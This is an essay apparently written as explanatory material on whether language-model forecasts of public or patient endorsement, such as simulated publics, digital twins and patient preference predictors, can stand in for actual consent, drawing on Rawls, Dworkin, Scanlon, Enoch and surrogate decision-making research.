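# Simulated publics and predicted endorsement as substitutes for human consent

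## Consent, endorsement and prediction

Predicted endorsement is a model's estimate that a person or group would accept a given proposal. Language models have made such estimates easy to produce, often without anyone asking the people concerned. Whether an accurate estimate could replace people's own agreement is a question for moral and political philosophy as much as for computer science, and the answer depends a good deal on what agreement does.

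Suppose a town has to settle a rule for an AI service that screens applications for subsidised housing. Under the draft rule, the service may reject an application on its own, and an official reviews the case only if the applicant appeals within fourteen days. The town council has bought a model's forecast that 64% of residents would accept the rule, but it has not asked anyone. Suppose also that a survey of every resident tomorrow would give the same figure. The council then has useful information, but the forecast does not establish that anyone has given it permission.

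### What consent does

Consent changes what people may do to one another. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, describes permissive consent as releasing other people from duties. For example, a surgeon has a duty not to cut someone open, and the patient's consent removes that duty. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, emphasizes how strange it is that a person can create or remove other people's rights and obligations just by deciding to make a promise, or to give or revoke consent. Opinions don't have this effect. A patient who tells her sister that the operation is an excellent idea has not yet given the surgeon permission to begin. If she signs the consent form, she gives permission even if she privately thinks the operation is a mistake.

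Consent can also bind the person who gives it. A tenant who signs a lease owes the rent even if she stops liking the flat, whereas someone who merely liked the flat owes nothing. The power to consent includes the power to refuse. In medicine, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes, this power lets a single non-expert veto some interventions, however many other people favour them. Patients can usually withdraw permission, too. The power to refuse is the hardest part of consent for a prediction to replace. If a surgeon may operate because a model predicts that the patient would agree, a patient who would in fact have refused loses the chance to do so.

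Actual consent can be defective. Simmons (1998), in *Forms and conditions*, requires that binding consent be voluntary, which rules out agreement obtained through coercion, undue influence, exploitation or an unfair bargaining advantage. The content of an agreement also matters, since most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave. Actual consent seldom meets the ideal, as when people click to accept terms they have not read, so it would be unfair to compare forecasts with that ideal.

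Philosophers disagree about what counts as consent, and *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) sets out the two main positions. On the mental state view, the permission exists as soon as a person forms the right state of mind, and telling others only reports it. On the behavioural view, consent requires some outward act. The mental state view seems to support the council's case better, since a good enough model might detect a state of mind that residents have not voiced, but only if they have formed one. Most residents have never heard of the fourteen-day deadline and have no attitude to it. The model estimates what they would decide if asked, which is hypothetical consent, the consent a person would give under stated conditions. Philosophers have long disputed whether hypothetical consent can bind anyone, most famously over John Rawls's imagined contract.

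### From opinion to ratification

Opinion, endorsement, consent and ratification are easily confused because one person can give all four. A resident may hold the opinion that software handles paperwork faster than the housing office. She may endorse the draft rule, which means that she looks favourably on this particular proposal and would accept it, and this is what the council's model estimates. If she applies for a flat and agrees to let the service screen her application, she consents, but only for herself. If she votes yes in a town referendum, she takes part in a ratification, a binding act by which the people concerned accept or reject a proposal. She might vote for a rule she dislikes as part of a bargain with her neighbours, or endorse a rule but not vote.

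If 64% of residents consented to the screening of their own applications, their consent would not release the council from any duty to the other 36%. A referendum does bind the people who lose it, but that needs an explanation. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that people who join together to form one political body each take on an obligation to accept the majority's decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) discusses both this view and later theories on which a decision binds because everyone could take part in making it on equal terms. On either account, a 64% vote in a referendum binds the minority because of the procedure that produced it, and a forecast of 64% involves no such procedure.

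The issue here is legitimacy, a decision-maker's right to decide for others, which is distinct from the quality of the decision. The philosopher Philip Pettit, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holds that a state that imposes its social order in the wrong way is illegitimate even if that order is just, and that a legitimate state may be unjust. Similarly, the housing rule could be excellent even if the council had no right to impose it on the basis of a forecast. Social scientists since Max Weber have also used "legitimacy" to mean people's belief that a regime is rightful. A model might predict that belief quite well without showing whether it is true.

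*Legitimacy as Affirmation* argues that a favourable attitude can license a state to rule, although it accepts that ordinary support has no such effect. A person who admires a charity does not thereby give it a claim on her money. The paper treats states as an exception because ruling is part of what a state is. On this view, citizens who affirm their state out of a conviction that its basic structure is right thereby license it to rule them, and cannot coherently reject its rule afterwards. If the argument works, an attitude can have some of the same effects as consent. The council would still need more than this, because affirmation in this sense is directed at the underlying political system, not at particular policies, and citizens must actually hold the attitude.

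### Where the 64% comes from

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, and users can give it almost any task that involves text. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation* mentions one such task, representing individual people's judgments. To do this, a user writes a persona, which is a description of a person (say, a retired bus driver of 67 who rents in the north of the town), places it before the survey question and instructs the model to answer as that person might. The description changes which answer is most probable. The user can repeat this with a thousand personas whose ages, incomes and districts match the town's census, then calculate the percentage that accept, such as 64%. The set of personas is a simulated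 public, which stands for a population. A digital twin applies the same idea to one resident, using her own past answers, interviews or records.

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) show how much a model's answers depend on the way the prompt describes the respondent. They gave a model 640 Korean personas, balanced by sex, age, education and region, and had each choose between two positions on eight policy questions. One question asked whether scarce climate money should go first to adaptation, such as flood defences, or to renewable energy. With no persona, 1% of the answers favoured adaptation. The share was 19% when the prompt described the respondent only as a Korean citizen, 89% when it supplied the four demographic facts, and 97% when it supplied a full life story. Among human respondents it was 70%. Personas therefore steer the model's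 answers, but establishing how accurately they do so takes a good deal of evidence.

### Which question the model answers

A forecast that 64% of residents would accept the rule is incomplete without the conditions under which they would accept it. The simplest thing to predict is what people would say if asked today. Opinion polls measure this, and *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes the result as a snapshot of readily available opinions on a fixed set of options. In the town, many residents might say yes because the housing office is slow and the new service sounds quick.

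A model might instead predict what people would say after learning more about an issue and discussing it. The deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised in 1988, comes closest to measuring this. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *What is Deliberative Polling®?* explains that organisers first poll a random sample, then send its members balanced briefing materials and bring them together for a weekend. The participants talk in small moderated groups, question experts and politicians, and answer the original questions again. Majority support sometimes falls below half. In a 2011 South Korean poll, support for the country having nuclear weapons fell from 53% to 34%. In a 2010 London poll, support for holding a referendum on leaving the European Union fell from 60% to 45%.

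Suppose the townspeople spend a weekend discussing the housing rule. They hear from an applicant who was in hospital when the rejection letter came, and support drops from 64% to 45%. Deliberation does not always reduce support. When South Korea held a deliberative poll in 2017 on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, 57.0% of panel members who took a side favoured resuming construction before they received any information. Jang and colleagues report that the figure was 59.3% after presentations and study materials, and 59.2% after a three-day session of deliberation. Nobody can infer the townspeople's considered answer from today's answer, or assume that the two differ.

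Discussion can also change the proposal. In November 2025, 503 people from the United States and India deliberated about AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI*, they were wary of agents in medicine and finance but open to these uses with safeguards, such as requiring the user to approve an action before the agent completes it. Similarly, the townspeople might return from their weekend willing to accept the service if an official checks every rejection. The 64% and 45% figures would not show this because both are about the draft.

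The town's situation is plausible. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* put proposals from Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms, including their use in housing, to 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. The organisers compared the results with control groups of 273 and 67. An exercise like this measures the considered views of only a few hundred people. For everyone else, the "considered judgment of the public" is hypothetical, as Revel and Pénigaud observe of deliberative polls in general.

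The target philosophers have cared about most is what people would say if they were ideally informed and rational. Immanuel Kant held that a law is rightful only if all the people under it could have consented to it, and Rawls appealed to what citizens could endorse as reasonable and rational. Under Kant's test, if an applicant who stands to lose a home over one missed letter could not have consented to the rule, the rule fails, however many of her neighbours like it. Idealisation might also support a rule that most people reject. Complete information might show that the service makes far fewer mistakes than tired officials do, and that every resident has good reason to accept a rule that a majority still opposes after the weekend of discussion.

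So residents of the same town could support the housing rule today, oppose it after discussion, and do either under ideal conditions. Forecasts of these three answers also differ in how far anyone can check them. An ordinary poll could test a forecast of current opinion, and a deliberative poll could test a forecast of considered opinion, at least for those who attend. No experiment can test a forecast of what ideally rational residents would say, because nobody can assemble such a group. Anyone who builds a model to make that forecast must first choose an account of rationality, and a council that likes the housing rule will be tempted to pick the account, or the kind of forecast, that favours it.

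### Evidence or authorisation

The council could treat its 64% as evidence, using it like any poll to learn what residents probably think, and perhaps to redraft the appeals deadline before a public meeting. The council or the voters would still make the decision. Or the council could treat the same output from the same model as authorisation, enacting the rule and telling anyone who objects that the residents have agreed. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a design that would allow this second use, in which citizens personalise AI agents that could vote on their behalf. Those citizens would at least have chosen their agents, whereas the residents in the example have made no such choice.

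The dispute is mainly about authorising use, but evidential use also has critics, and they have a case. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* (Luo, Arora and Guirado, 2026) points out that a simulation of immigrants' behaviour could help a government design better services or find the most effective way to drive immigrants out. It adds that nobody can check a forecast of events that never take place. But these are objections to abuse and error, and similar ones apply to surveys and government records. An objection specific to authorising use has to hold even if the 64% is exactly right and the council means well.

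Revel and Pénigaud welcome AI summaries of public opinion as tools of discovery but object to binding use of them, which they call "profoundly disempowering". Everyone can follow how a count of votes works, and everyone knows that everyone else can. The same is not true of a language model's inferences, and a model cannot answer for a decision as an official can. Better methods of inspecting models might weaken the complaint about opacity but would not address the one about responsibility.

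Officials can come to treat a prediction as consent without deciding to. Legislators often lack the technical knowledge to question a simulation, and Luo and colleagues argue that it then "does not inform their judgment but rather substitutes for it". In *Cognitive Digital Twins*, Bonagiri, Sepúlveda-Arias and colleagues (2026) use the term representational authority for the underlying problem, in which officials hear that a simulated community would accept a policy and treat the simulation as the community itself. They expect the risk to grow where real participation would be slower, more expensive or more likely to produce resistance. A council might cancel a public meeting because the forecast makes the result look settled, without ever announcing that the forecast counts as a vote. A practical test is whether residents could still stop the rule by turning up and saying no. If they could,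 the council was using the 64% as evidence and not as consent.

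## Rawls's imagined agreement and whether it can bind real people

The best-known imagined agreement in modern philosophy comes from *A Theory of Justice* (1971), by the American philosopher John Rawls. Rawls wanted principles for judging the basic structure of a society, meaning its constitution, property law, economy and the family. People disagree about such principles, and their opinions tend to depend on their circumstances. For example, rich people may be more likely than poor people to think high taxes are unjust. To remove this influence, Rawls proposed working out what people would agree to if none of them knew whether they were rich or poor.

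He called this situation the original position. The people in it, known as the parties, choose from behind a "veil of ignorance". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, they know general facts about psychology, economics and the other sciences, but nothing about their own characteristics, their ideas of a good life or the history of their society. They receive a list of the main conceptions of justice in the philosophical tradition and choose the one that best serves their own interests. Since each party could turn out to be any member of the society, he has to consider every member's interests to protect his own.

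Rawls argued that the parties would settle on two cautious principles. Everyone would have the most political liberty compatible with the same liberty for others, and society would allow inequalities of wealth and power only if they made its worst-off members better off. The economist John Harsanyi, who used a similar veil, thought the parties would assume an equal chance of being anybody and would choose whatever produced the highest average well-being. The parties are imaginary, so the disagreement can't be settled by asking them.

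Rawls's veil of ignorance hides from the parties everything that might make them disagree. The same arguments therefore convince them all, and one party's choice represents everyone's, so running the thought experiment with a thousand personas would be no better than running it with one.

### "No contract at all"

In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin assumed that Rawls was right about what the parties would choose and asked why their choice should matter to people who never took part. An actual contract binds even someone who miscalculated when he signed it, but an agreement that nobody made has no such force, and Dworkin called it "no contract at all".

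Dworkin's main example is a game of poker. In the middle of a hand, two players discover that the deck is a card short. One proposes throwing the hand in, and the other refuses because he is about to win. He might well have agreed to this if someone had suggested it before the game, but he did not. Dworkin thinks that saying he would have agreed is only a way of pointing out that the proposal is fair and sensible. If it is, that is a good argument for throwing the hand in, with or without the imaginary agreement. If the player can show that the proposal is unfair, he has no other argument to answer.

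Sometimes the imaginary agreement does not even point to a good argument. The player might have accepted the rule beforehand only because he was desperate for a game and would have agreed to anything. He can admit this and still say he was lucky that nobody asked. A forecast of acceptance can have the same defect. A model could correctly predict that 64% of residents would accept the town's housing rule, but some of them may accept it because they badly need a flat and expect no better terms.

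In the painting example, a man who doesn't know what his painting is worth would have sold it for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. His willingness to sell on Monday wouldn't justify a court in forcing him to sell at that price on Wednesday. Dworkin thinks Rawls's argument is flawed in the same way. The parties choose cautious principles because they don't know their own talents, but real people do know theirs, and some would do better under less cautious principles.

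A defender of Rawls can reply that the owner has every right to use what he learned on Tuesday, whereas nobody should use knowledge of their own talents to pick principles of justice. Dworkin considers a similar reply and answers with a dilemma. If the less cautious principles are obviously unfair, one can reject them for that reason without the veil. If they are not obviously unfair, the veil changes what people would want as well as removing unfair options, and Rawls still has to explain why they should accept the result. Dworkin may be overlooking that the veil could help people notice unfairness that is not obvious.

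Dworkin gives hypothetical consent some weight in one case. A doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, has every reason to think that he would agree to a transfusion, and gives him one. The man later condemns the doctor, perhaps because he has converted to a religion that forbids transfusions. The doctor can fairly answer that the man would have agreed. Unlike the owner of the painting, the patient was inclined to say yes at the time and in the circumstances of the decision, so he lost nothing when the doctor did not consult him.

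The council's best argument is that a forecast of what residents would say today is closer to the transfusion than to the original position, because it concerns real people with the knowledge they have on the day of the decision. But unlike the doctor, the council can ask the people affected. The doctor's prediction was also about the one man he was treating, whereas the council's forecast implies that 36% of residents would not accept the rule, and those residents lose something if nobody consults them.

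### Reasons instead of obligations

Rawls anticipated the question of why anyone should care about an agreement that never takes place. He answered, in a passage Dworkin quotes at length, that the conditions built into the original position are "ones that we do in fact accept", or that philosophical reflection could persuade people to accept. Most people already believe, for instance, that being born rich is no argument for a tax system that favours the rich. The veil turns convictions like this into a procedure, which helps people see what else follows from them. An encyclopedia entry, *Veil of Ignorance in Rawlsian Theory*, accordingly describes the original position as a thought experiment about justice rather than a social contract.

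The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* sets out a general model of theories like Rawls's. Imaginary choosers (for Rawls, the parties) select rules (his two principles) in a specified setting (the original position). Their choice gives the real people who have to live under the rules a reason to endorse and follow them, but only insofar as those people can share the reasons behind the choice. In the encyclopedia's example, perfectly rational and fully informed choosers might have no religious beliefs, and so no interest in religious freedom. Their agreement would be of little help to a society of believers who disagree about religion.

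The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls most contemporary contract theory "doubly counterfactual". The first counterfactual is what citizens would agree to if someone surveyed them. The second replaces those citizens with better-informed or more impartial versions of themselves. Theorists have seldom surveyed anyone, even about the first, and have mostly imagined the answer. A language model could take over that work and might well do it better, but its answer would still only show what people have reason to accept.

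In *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, the philosopher Cynthia Stark (2000) gives a detailed defence along these lines. She calls Dworkin's objection the "standard indictment" because so many philosophers accept it, and she agrees that hypothetical consent creates no obligations in politics. Suppose someone weeds a neighbour's garden unasked and then demands $25, arguing that she would have agreed to pay it. Even if he is right about her, he has no claim to the money, whereas her actual agreement would have given him an enforceable right to it.

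Stark defends contract theorists by arguing that they do not need hypothetical consent to bind anyone. Most moral duties do not depend on consent; torture, for example, is wrong whether or not the torturer has agreed to refrain from it. In politics, she separates the justification of a principle from the duty to obey it. If ideal choosers would adopt a principle, that can show that real citizens have reason to adopt it too. (Stark calls such a principle "legitimate", a weaker sense of the word than a right to decide for others.) Contract theorists need a further argument to show that citizens must obey the principle or that the state may force them to. For this, Rawls relied on what he called the natural duty of justice, which requires people to support and comply with existing just institutions that apply to them.

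The natural duty of justice is a slightly awkward replacement for hypothetical agreement, because Rawls supports the duty by arguing that the parties in the original position would choose it. Stark answers that the duty is a moral principle, and that moral principles do not get their force from consent. That seems fair, but it leaves the imagined agreement with a modest role. A government that wants to use Rawls's argument to justify coercing people needs institutions that are in fact just, and a prediction that people would accept those institutions does not show that they are. If the government appeals to consent instead, Stark holds that "[o]nly actual consent sanctions coercion."

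Rawls also thought that a society comes as close as it can to being a voluntary scheme when it is governed by principles that free and equal people would accept. The philosopher Thomas Nagel makes a similar claim, noting that people are born into political systems and mostly cannot leave. Stark finds this misleading. A patient may have every reason to undergo an operation, but if surgeons perform it against her will, she has not undergone it voluntarily. Nagel's point also does not extend to decisions like a housing rule, because a town can vote on one even though nobody can offer each new generation a choice of political system.

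### Principles no one could reasonably reject

The Harvard philosopher T. M. Scanlon developed a version of the contract without the veil of ignorance. Under his 1998 formula, an act is wrong if it breaks any set of rules for living together that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". The people in Scanlon's test know who they are and what they stand to lose. They take account of others because they want to be able to justify their actions to them.

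The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* describes the test as a comparison between the objections that individuals could make to a principle and the objections that other individuals could make to the alternatives. A person burdened by a principle cannot reasonably reject it if every alternative would put a heavier burden on somebody else. Many people's small complaints cannot together outweigh one person's serious complaint. Scanlon imagines a choice between leaving an innocent person to suffer electric shocks and interrupting a televised sporting event that millions are enjoying. No viewer has an objection as strong as that of the person being shocked, however many viewers there are.

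The viewers could easily win a vote, which is one reason Scanlon's test is based on reasons rather than votes. A vote gives a mild preference the same weight as a desperate one. Scanlon's formula also concerns what people *could* reasonably reject, not what they happen to object to, so cruelty is wrong even if its victim never complains. Scanlon worried, too, that self-sacrificing people might agree to principles that were very bad for them, and he did not think their agreement would make it right to treat them badly. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) somewhat regrets calling his view "contractualism", because the name suggests that morality rests on some actual or hypothetical agreement, while he thinks it rests on people's reasons for accepting or rejecting principles.

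Under the town's housing rule, an applicant who misses the appeals deadline because she is in hospital could lose a home. Having an official check every rejection would cause other residents some delay. If that delay is the only burden on them, she can reasonably reject the rule, whether 64% or 99% of residents would vote for it. But if the checks would leave other families homeless for months, her objection may no longer be the strongest. A model could help establish who would bear which burdens, but deciding whose objection is strongest would take a moral judgment.

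Critics have argued that the test is redundant because we must already know that a principle permits wrongful acts before we can say it is reasonable to reject it. Contractualists answer that "because it is wrong" cannot be one of the objections, since wrongness is the result of comparing what different principles do to particular people. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued against the ban on adding complaints together and would let people object that a principle makes things worse overall, though his version still adds up benefits and burdens rather than votes.

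### Does hypothetical consent do any work?

David Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, discusses two worries in this literature and thinks neither is conclusive. One is that hypothetical consent cannot substitute for actual consent, because consenting is the use of a power and an unused power changes nothing, just as a runner does not get the medal merely because she would have won under other conditions.

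The other worry is that hypothetical consent does no work of its own. Suppose an unconscious patient would have agreed to a blood transfusion. She would have agreed because she wants to live, fears death and cares about people and projects. These already look like good enough reasons to give her the blood. Enoch calls the precise version of this thought the Transitivity Argument. Applied to the patient, it goes as follows:

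1. The transfusion is permissible because she would have consented to it.
2. She would have consented because of her underlying reasons, such as her wish to live.
3. If one thing holds because of another, and that in turn holds because of a third, then the original thing holds because of the third.
4. So the transfusion is permissible because of her underlying reasons.
5. So her hypothetical consent does no work in making the transfusion permissible.

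The argument assumes its first premise, the view under attack, in order to undermine it. Denying the second premise would mean saying that she would consent for no reason, which is implausible because we imagine her awake in order to imagine her responding to reasons. The third premise can be denied, but Enoch thinks that doing so without further explanation would have serious drawbacks. He does see a possible equivocation. Bad reasons might cause her to consent without justifying anything, in which case "because" would mean different things in the opening premises. This objection does not help in the political case, where theorists ask what citizens would accept if they were rational and so already have good reasons in mind.

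Hypothetical consent could still serve as evidence under this conclusion. People who ask what Jesus would do may find the question a reliable guide without believing that an act is right because Jesus would do it. Enoch accepts this use but thinks that hypothetical consent sometimes matters in itself.

He also shows that the two worries are worse in combination, using the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron's distinction between theories of consent based on a person's will and those based on her reasons. If her will is what matters, hypothetical consent seems useless, because it shows only that she would have exercised her will, not that she did. If her reasons are what matter, they seem to justify the act directly, without any need for consent. In defending Rawls, Stark accepts the emphasis on reasons and so gives up any claim that the imagined agreement expresses the will of actual citizens.

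Enoch accepts the Transitivity Argument's point that the permission ultimately rests on the patient's reasons, but he denies that this makes her hypothetical consent redundant. He compares her consent to solubility. Whether a substance dissolves in water depends on its physical structure, but several structures may make it soluble. If they all have the same biological effect, solubility explains that effect better than any one structure does. Similarly, the patient might have consented out of love of life, duty to her family, blind obedience to doctors or a wish to finish a philosophy paper. If the doctor may proceed in every case where she would have consented, and only in those cases, what matters to the doctor is that she would have consented, whatever her reason.

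This answer is less convincing when the imagined conditions already include a moral verdict, as they do in David Estlund's theory of normative consent, from *Democratic Authority* (2008). Estlund argues that if it would be wrong for a person to refuse consent to an authority, refusing does not free them from it. Suppose a theatre catches fire, an usher takes charge, and a man in the audience would wrongly refuse to accept her authority. On Estlund's theory, he is still subject to it. The theory keeps a link with consent without giving unreasonable people a veto. But something must make his refusal wrong, such as the danger to everyone else, and that danger seems enough to explain why he should do as the usher tells him.

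Gopal Sreenivasan raised an objection of this kind in 2009, and Enoch thinks that normative consent is especially vulnerable to the Transitivity Argument. Enoch also recalls hearing Estlund defend normative consent with something like the point about solubility. The defence might be that many different facts could make it wrong to refuse, and that the authority follows whichever of them does. Even if this defence works, the theory is of little use to someone with a good predictor. An accurate model of the man would predict his refusal, and on Estlund's view that refusal does not count because it is wrong.

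### Deep commitments and the last word

Enoch addresses the worry about substitutes by asking why actual consent matters. Hypothetical water is useless because it can't quench thirst, which is what people want water for. Hypothetical consent is useless only if it fails to serve the purposes of actual consent, and Enoch thinks there are at least two such purposes.

Enoch compares five patients who need a blood transfusion to survive. One is unconscious and would happily have agreed. Two are Christian Scientists, whose religion in his example forbids transfusions, and two have a severe fear of needles. In each pair, one patient is conscious and refuses, while the other is unconscious but would refuse if awake.

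Enoch thinks that a doctor may treat the unconscious patient who fears needles. He finds it more troubling to treat the unconscious Christian Scientist, although he is unsure whether it would be wrong. He explains the difference by the depth of the commitment. The Christian Scientist identifies with her faith and wants it to guide what she does, whereas the other patient may regard his fear as an affliction and wish to be rid of it. Overriding her faith therefore attacks who she is in a way that overriding his fear does not. Enoch calls the interest at stake nonalienation, the interest in being treated in line with one's own deep commitments. What the patients would say if asked cannot explain the difference, because both would refuse treatment. What they would say if they were rational cannot explain it either, because one can suppose that rationality would rid him of the fear and her of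 the faith.

In Enoch's other example, his daughter worries about his health and sometimes refuses to pass him the salt at dinner, even after he tells her that he understands the risk and wants it anyway. Her refusal does not threaten any of his deep commitments, but it offends against his autonomy because whether to salt his dinner is his own business. Enoch uses "sovereignty" for the interest in having the last word on matters that are one's own to decide.

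Hypothetical consent can serve nonalienation. A doctor who withholds blood from the unconscious Christian Scientist respects her commitments even though she has made no decision about this transfusion. It cannot serve sovereignty. If the salt is Enoch's to decide about and he has asked for it, it does not matter what he would have wanted under better conditions. The distinction gives the following results for the five patients:

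| Patient | Answer to the transfusion | Is sovereignty at stake? | Is nonalienation at stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious, no objection | Would agree | Not in the same way | No |
| Unconscious, fears needles | Would refuse | Not in the same way | Hardly |
| Unconscious Christian Scientist | Would refuse | Not in the same way | Yes |
| Conscious, fears needles | Refuses | Yes | Hardly |
| Conscious Christian Scientist | Refuses | Yes | Yes |

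Sovereignty probably covers more unconscious patients than Enoch allows, namely those who decided while they could. If the conscious patient who fears needles refuses treatment and then passes out, Enoch thinks the main problem with treating him is gone. This is hard to accept, because the patient has already used his power to refuse, and it is natural to think his refusal still stands.

The balance between the two interests varies with the subject. Enoch argues that sovereignty matters so much in sex that a refusal stands even if the person would have agreed under other conditions. He thinks politics is close to this. If a dictatorship governed in line with everyone's deep commitments, that would count in its favour, but it would still be a dictatorship. He concludes that attempts to base political authority on hypothetical consent are "hopeless". In *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part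 I*, Enoch (2020) makes the same point about single policies. A policy that fits a person's commitments may not alienate her, but it can still infringe her sovereignty if the state enforces it without her actual consent.

Extending the salt example to politics needs more argument than this. The salt concerns one man, whereas a housing rule affects a whole town, and people who lose a referendum do not get the final say either. Each resident can reasonably claim an equal share in the final decision. That claim is weaker than Enoch's claim to the salt, but a forecast still does not satisfy it.

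### What a perfect predictor would settle

Dworkin and Stark assume in their objections that the claim about what people would have done is true, so better evidence for it does not answer them. A model might be able to predict, without error, how any person would answer any question under any conditions. Even if it predicted that the poker player would have accepted a rule about short decks, and that the gardener's neighbour would have agreed to pay $25, the player would not actually have agreed to the rule and the neighbour would still owe nothing.

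The model would also predict conflicting answers, and no one could act on all of them. The owner of the painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday but would refuse on Wednesday. Enoch describes a weak-willed Christian Scientist who is deeply committed to his faith but would, if he were conscious and facing death, give in and ask for a blood transfusion. A prediction of what he would say favours the transfusion, while a prediction based on his commitments counts against it, and both can be accurate. Enoch does not know what to say about the case where this patient is unconscious, and more accurate predictions would not settle it.

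Prediction is most useful when the person cannot be asked and the main concern is nonalienation. Many unconscious patients are in this situation, which explains the interest in medical tools that predict patients' choices. But a tool that predicts only yes or no would miss what matters to Enoch, since the Christian Scientist and the patient who fears needles would give the same answer. If an AI system is designed to act on what people would agree to, its designers must likewise choose which hypothetical answer to use. They must also explain why that answer should count when people are available to give a real one.

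People may care about being asked even when they would say yes. Enoch mentions an example from the philosopher Japa Pallikkathayil, in which a colleague would gladly lend a book to anyone who asked but would resent someone who borrowed it without asking. Many of the town's residents may likewise be willing to accept the housing rule in a vote but angry with a council that adopted it without one. If so, a perfect model would predict both the 64% support for the rule and many residents' objection to the council's using the model in place of a vote.

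## Predicting what an unconscious patient would choose

Doctors routinely rely on hypothetical consent because many of their patients cannot give actual consent. Funer and Hempeler (2026), in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, report that when doctors need an important decision from adults in hospital, a quarter to a third of those patients lack decision-making capacity, the ability to understand a choice and weigh its consequences. The bioethicist David Wendler told the journalist Stacey Kusterbeck that, on current estimates, someone other than the patient makes more than 75% of end-of-life decisions.

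*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical difficulty. S, a married woman of 26, collapses at home when her heart stops. An ambulance crew resuscitates her, but her brain has gone too long without oxygen. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and her parents strongly disagree about whether she would have wanted the feeding to continue.

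### Substituted judgment

Funer and Hempeler describe a widely accepted order of three standards for surrogates, the people who decide for a patient. If the patient stated her wishes while she had capacity, in conversation or in a written advance directive, the surrogate follows them. If she did not, the surrogate uses her values, past decisions and remarks on related subjects to infer what she would have chosen. If there is no such evidence, or she never had capacity, the surrogate chooses whatever would benefit her most.

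Bioethicists call the middle course substituted judgment. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, divide it into a counterfactual question and a normative claim. The question is what the patient would decide in her present circumstances if she had the capacity to choose. The claim is that the right decision is the one she would make. An AI system might help answer the question, but it could not support the claim, which rests on the idea that S was once entitled to run her own life and that her doctors can still respect this by deciding as she would have.

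Some people reject the normative claim or think the family's welfare should also count. Practice also varies. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors in Singapore consider the patient's best interests in every decision and have no legal duty to follow an advance care plan when deciding about resuscitation.

### How often surrogates guess wrong

Nobody can check a surrogate's answer about S, so researchers study people who can still speak for themselves. They describe an imaginary illness to a patient, ask whether she would want a certain treatment, and compare her answer with her surrogate's prediction. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 such studies, with 151 scenarios, 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and 19,526 paired answers. The surrogates were right 68% of the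 time. They did no better when the patient had chosen them or when the two had discussed the patient's wishes beforehand.

Earp and colleagues describe surrogates as only slightly better than chance, which seems harsh if chance means tossing a coin. But a coin toss is also too low a baseline. If 68% of patients would refuse a treatment, someone who predicted refusal every time would be as accurate as the average surrogate without knowing anything about them. The same caution applies to accuracy figures for machines.

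People may also choose differently in a real emergency than in an imaginary one, and their wishes change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a systematic review in which most patients' preferences about end-of-life care stayed stable but about 30% changed unpredictably. Even a surrogate who perfectly remembered the patient's last stated wishes would sometimes be relying on outdated ones.

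Relias Media's *Making health decisions for others not easy on surrogate* summarises Wendler and Annette Rid's 2011 review of 40 studies. At least a third of surrogates suffered emotionally from making the decision, most often through stress, guilt or doubt about whether they had chosen correctly. Knowing which treatment fitted the patient's preferences most often eased this distress. Surrogates may also confuse the patient's outlook with their own. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study in which surrogates' own values, and their assumptions about life with dementia, seemed to contribute to their recommendations.

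### Two kinds of predictor

In 2014 Rid and Wendler proposed a statistical tool, the Patient Preference Predictor (PPP), to improve on these guesses. Researchers would ask a large sample of the population which treatments they would want in various medical situations, and record each person's age, sex, education, religion and other characteristics. An algorithm would then work out which characteristics go with which answers. Wilkinson and colleagues give the example of a 65-year-old woman with late-stage cancer and a chest infection. The PPP would use the answers of thousands of similar people to estimate whether she would want intensive care.

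According to Funer and Hempeler, Rid and Wendler imagined three roles for the tool. Doctors and surrogates could discuss its prediction, treat it as a "weak default" and follow it unless the surrogate objected, or treat it as a "strong default" and follow it unless they had compelling reasons to think it conflicted with the patient's values. Using the prediction as a discussion aid is clearly evidential use, while a strong default comes close to authorising use. Other writers have gone further, suggesting that when a patient has no legally authorised surrogate, the decision should be left to an algorithm instead of the family.

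Earp and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, proposed the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, in 2024. Developers would fine-tune an existing language model by training it further on a smaller collection of the patient's own text, such as emails, blog posts, health records, or answers to questionnaires about treatment. They could give a medical questionnaire more influence than a shopping history by repeating it more often during training. If the patient had left too little text, her relatives could supply information about her. The P4 might estimate that S would want her feeding to continue, even if most women of her age and background would not.

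The P4 would also estimate how certain S would be, and how she would want other people to reach the decision. Earp and colleagues would use it only where advance instructions are missing or insufficient, and preferably with permission the patient gave beforehand. They take no position on what to do if she gave no permission. Her surrogate might consent for her, developers might use only what she had published, or doctors might do without the tool.

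### What researchers have built and tested

The P4 is still a proposal. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues wrote in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (April 2026) that they had not yet completed and formally tested a detailed prototype.

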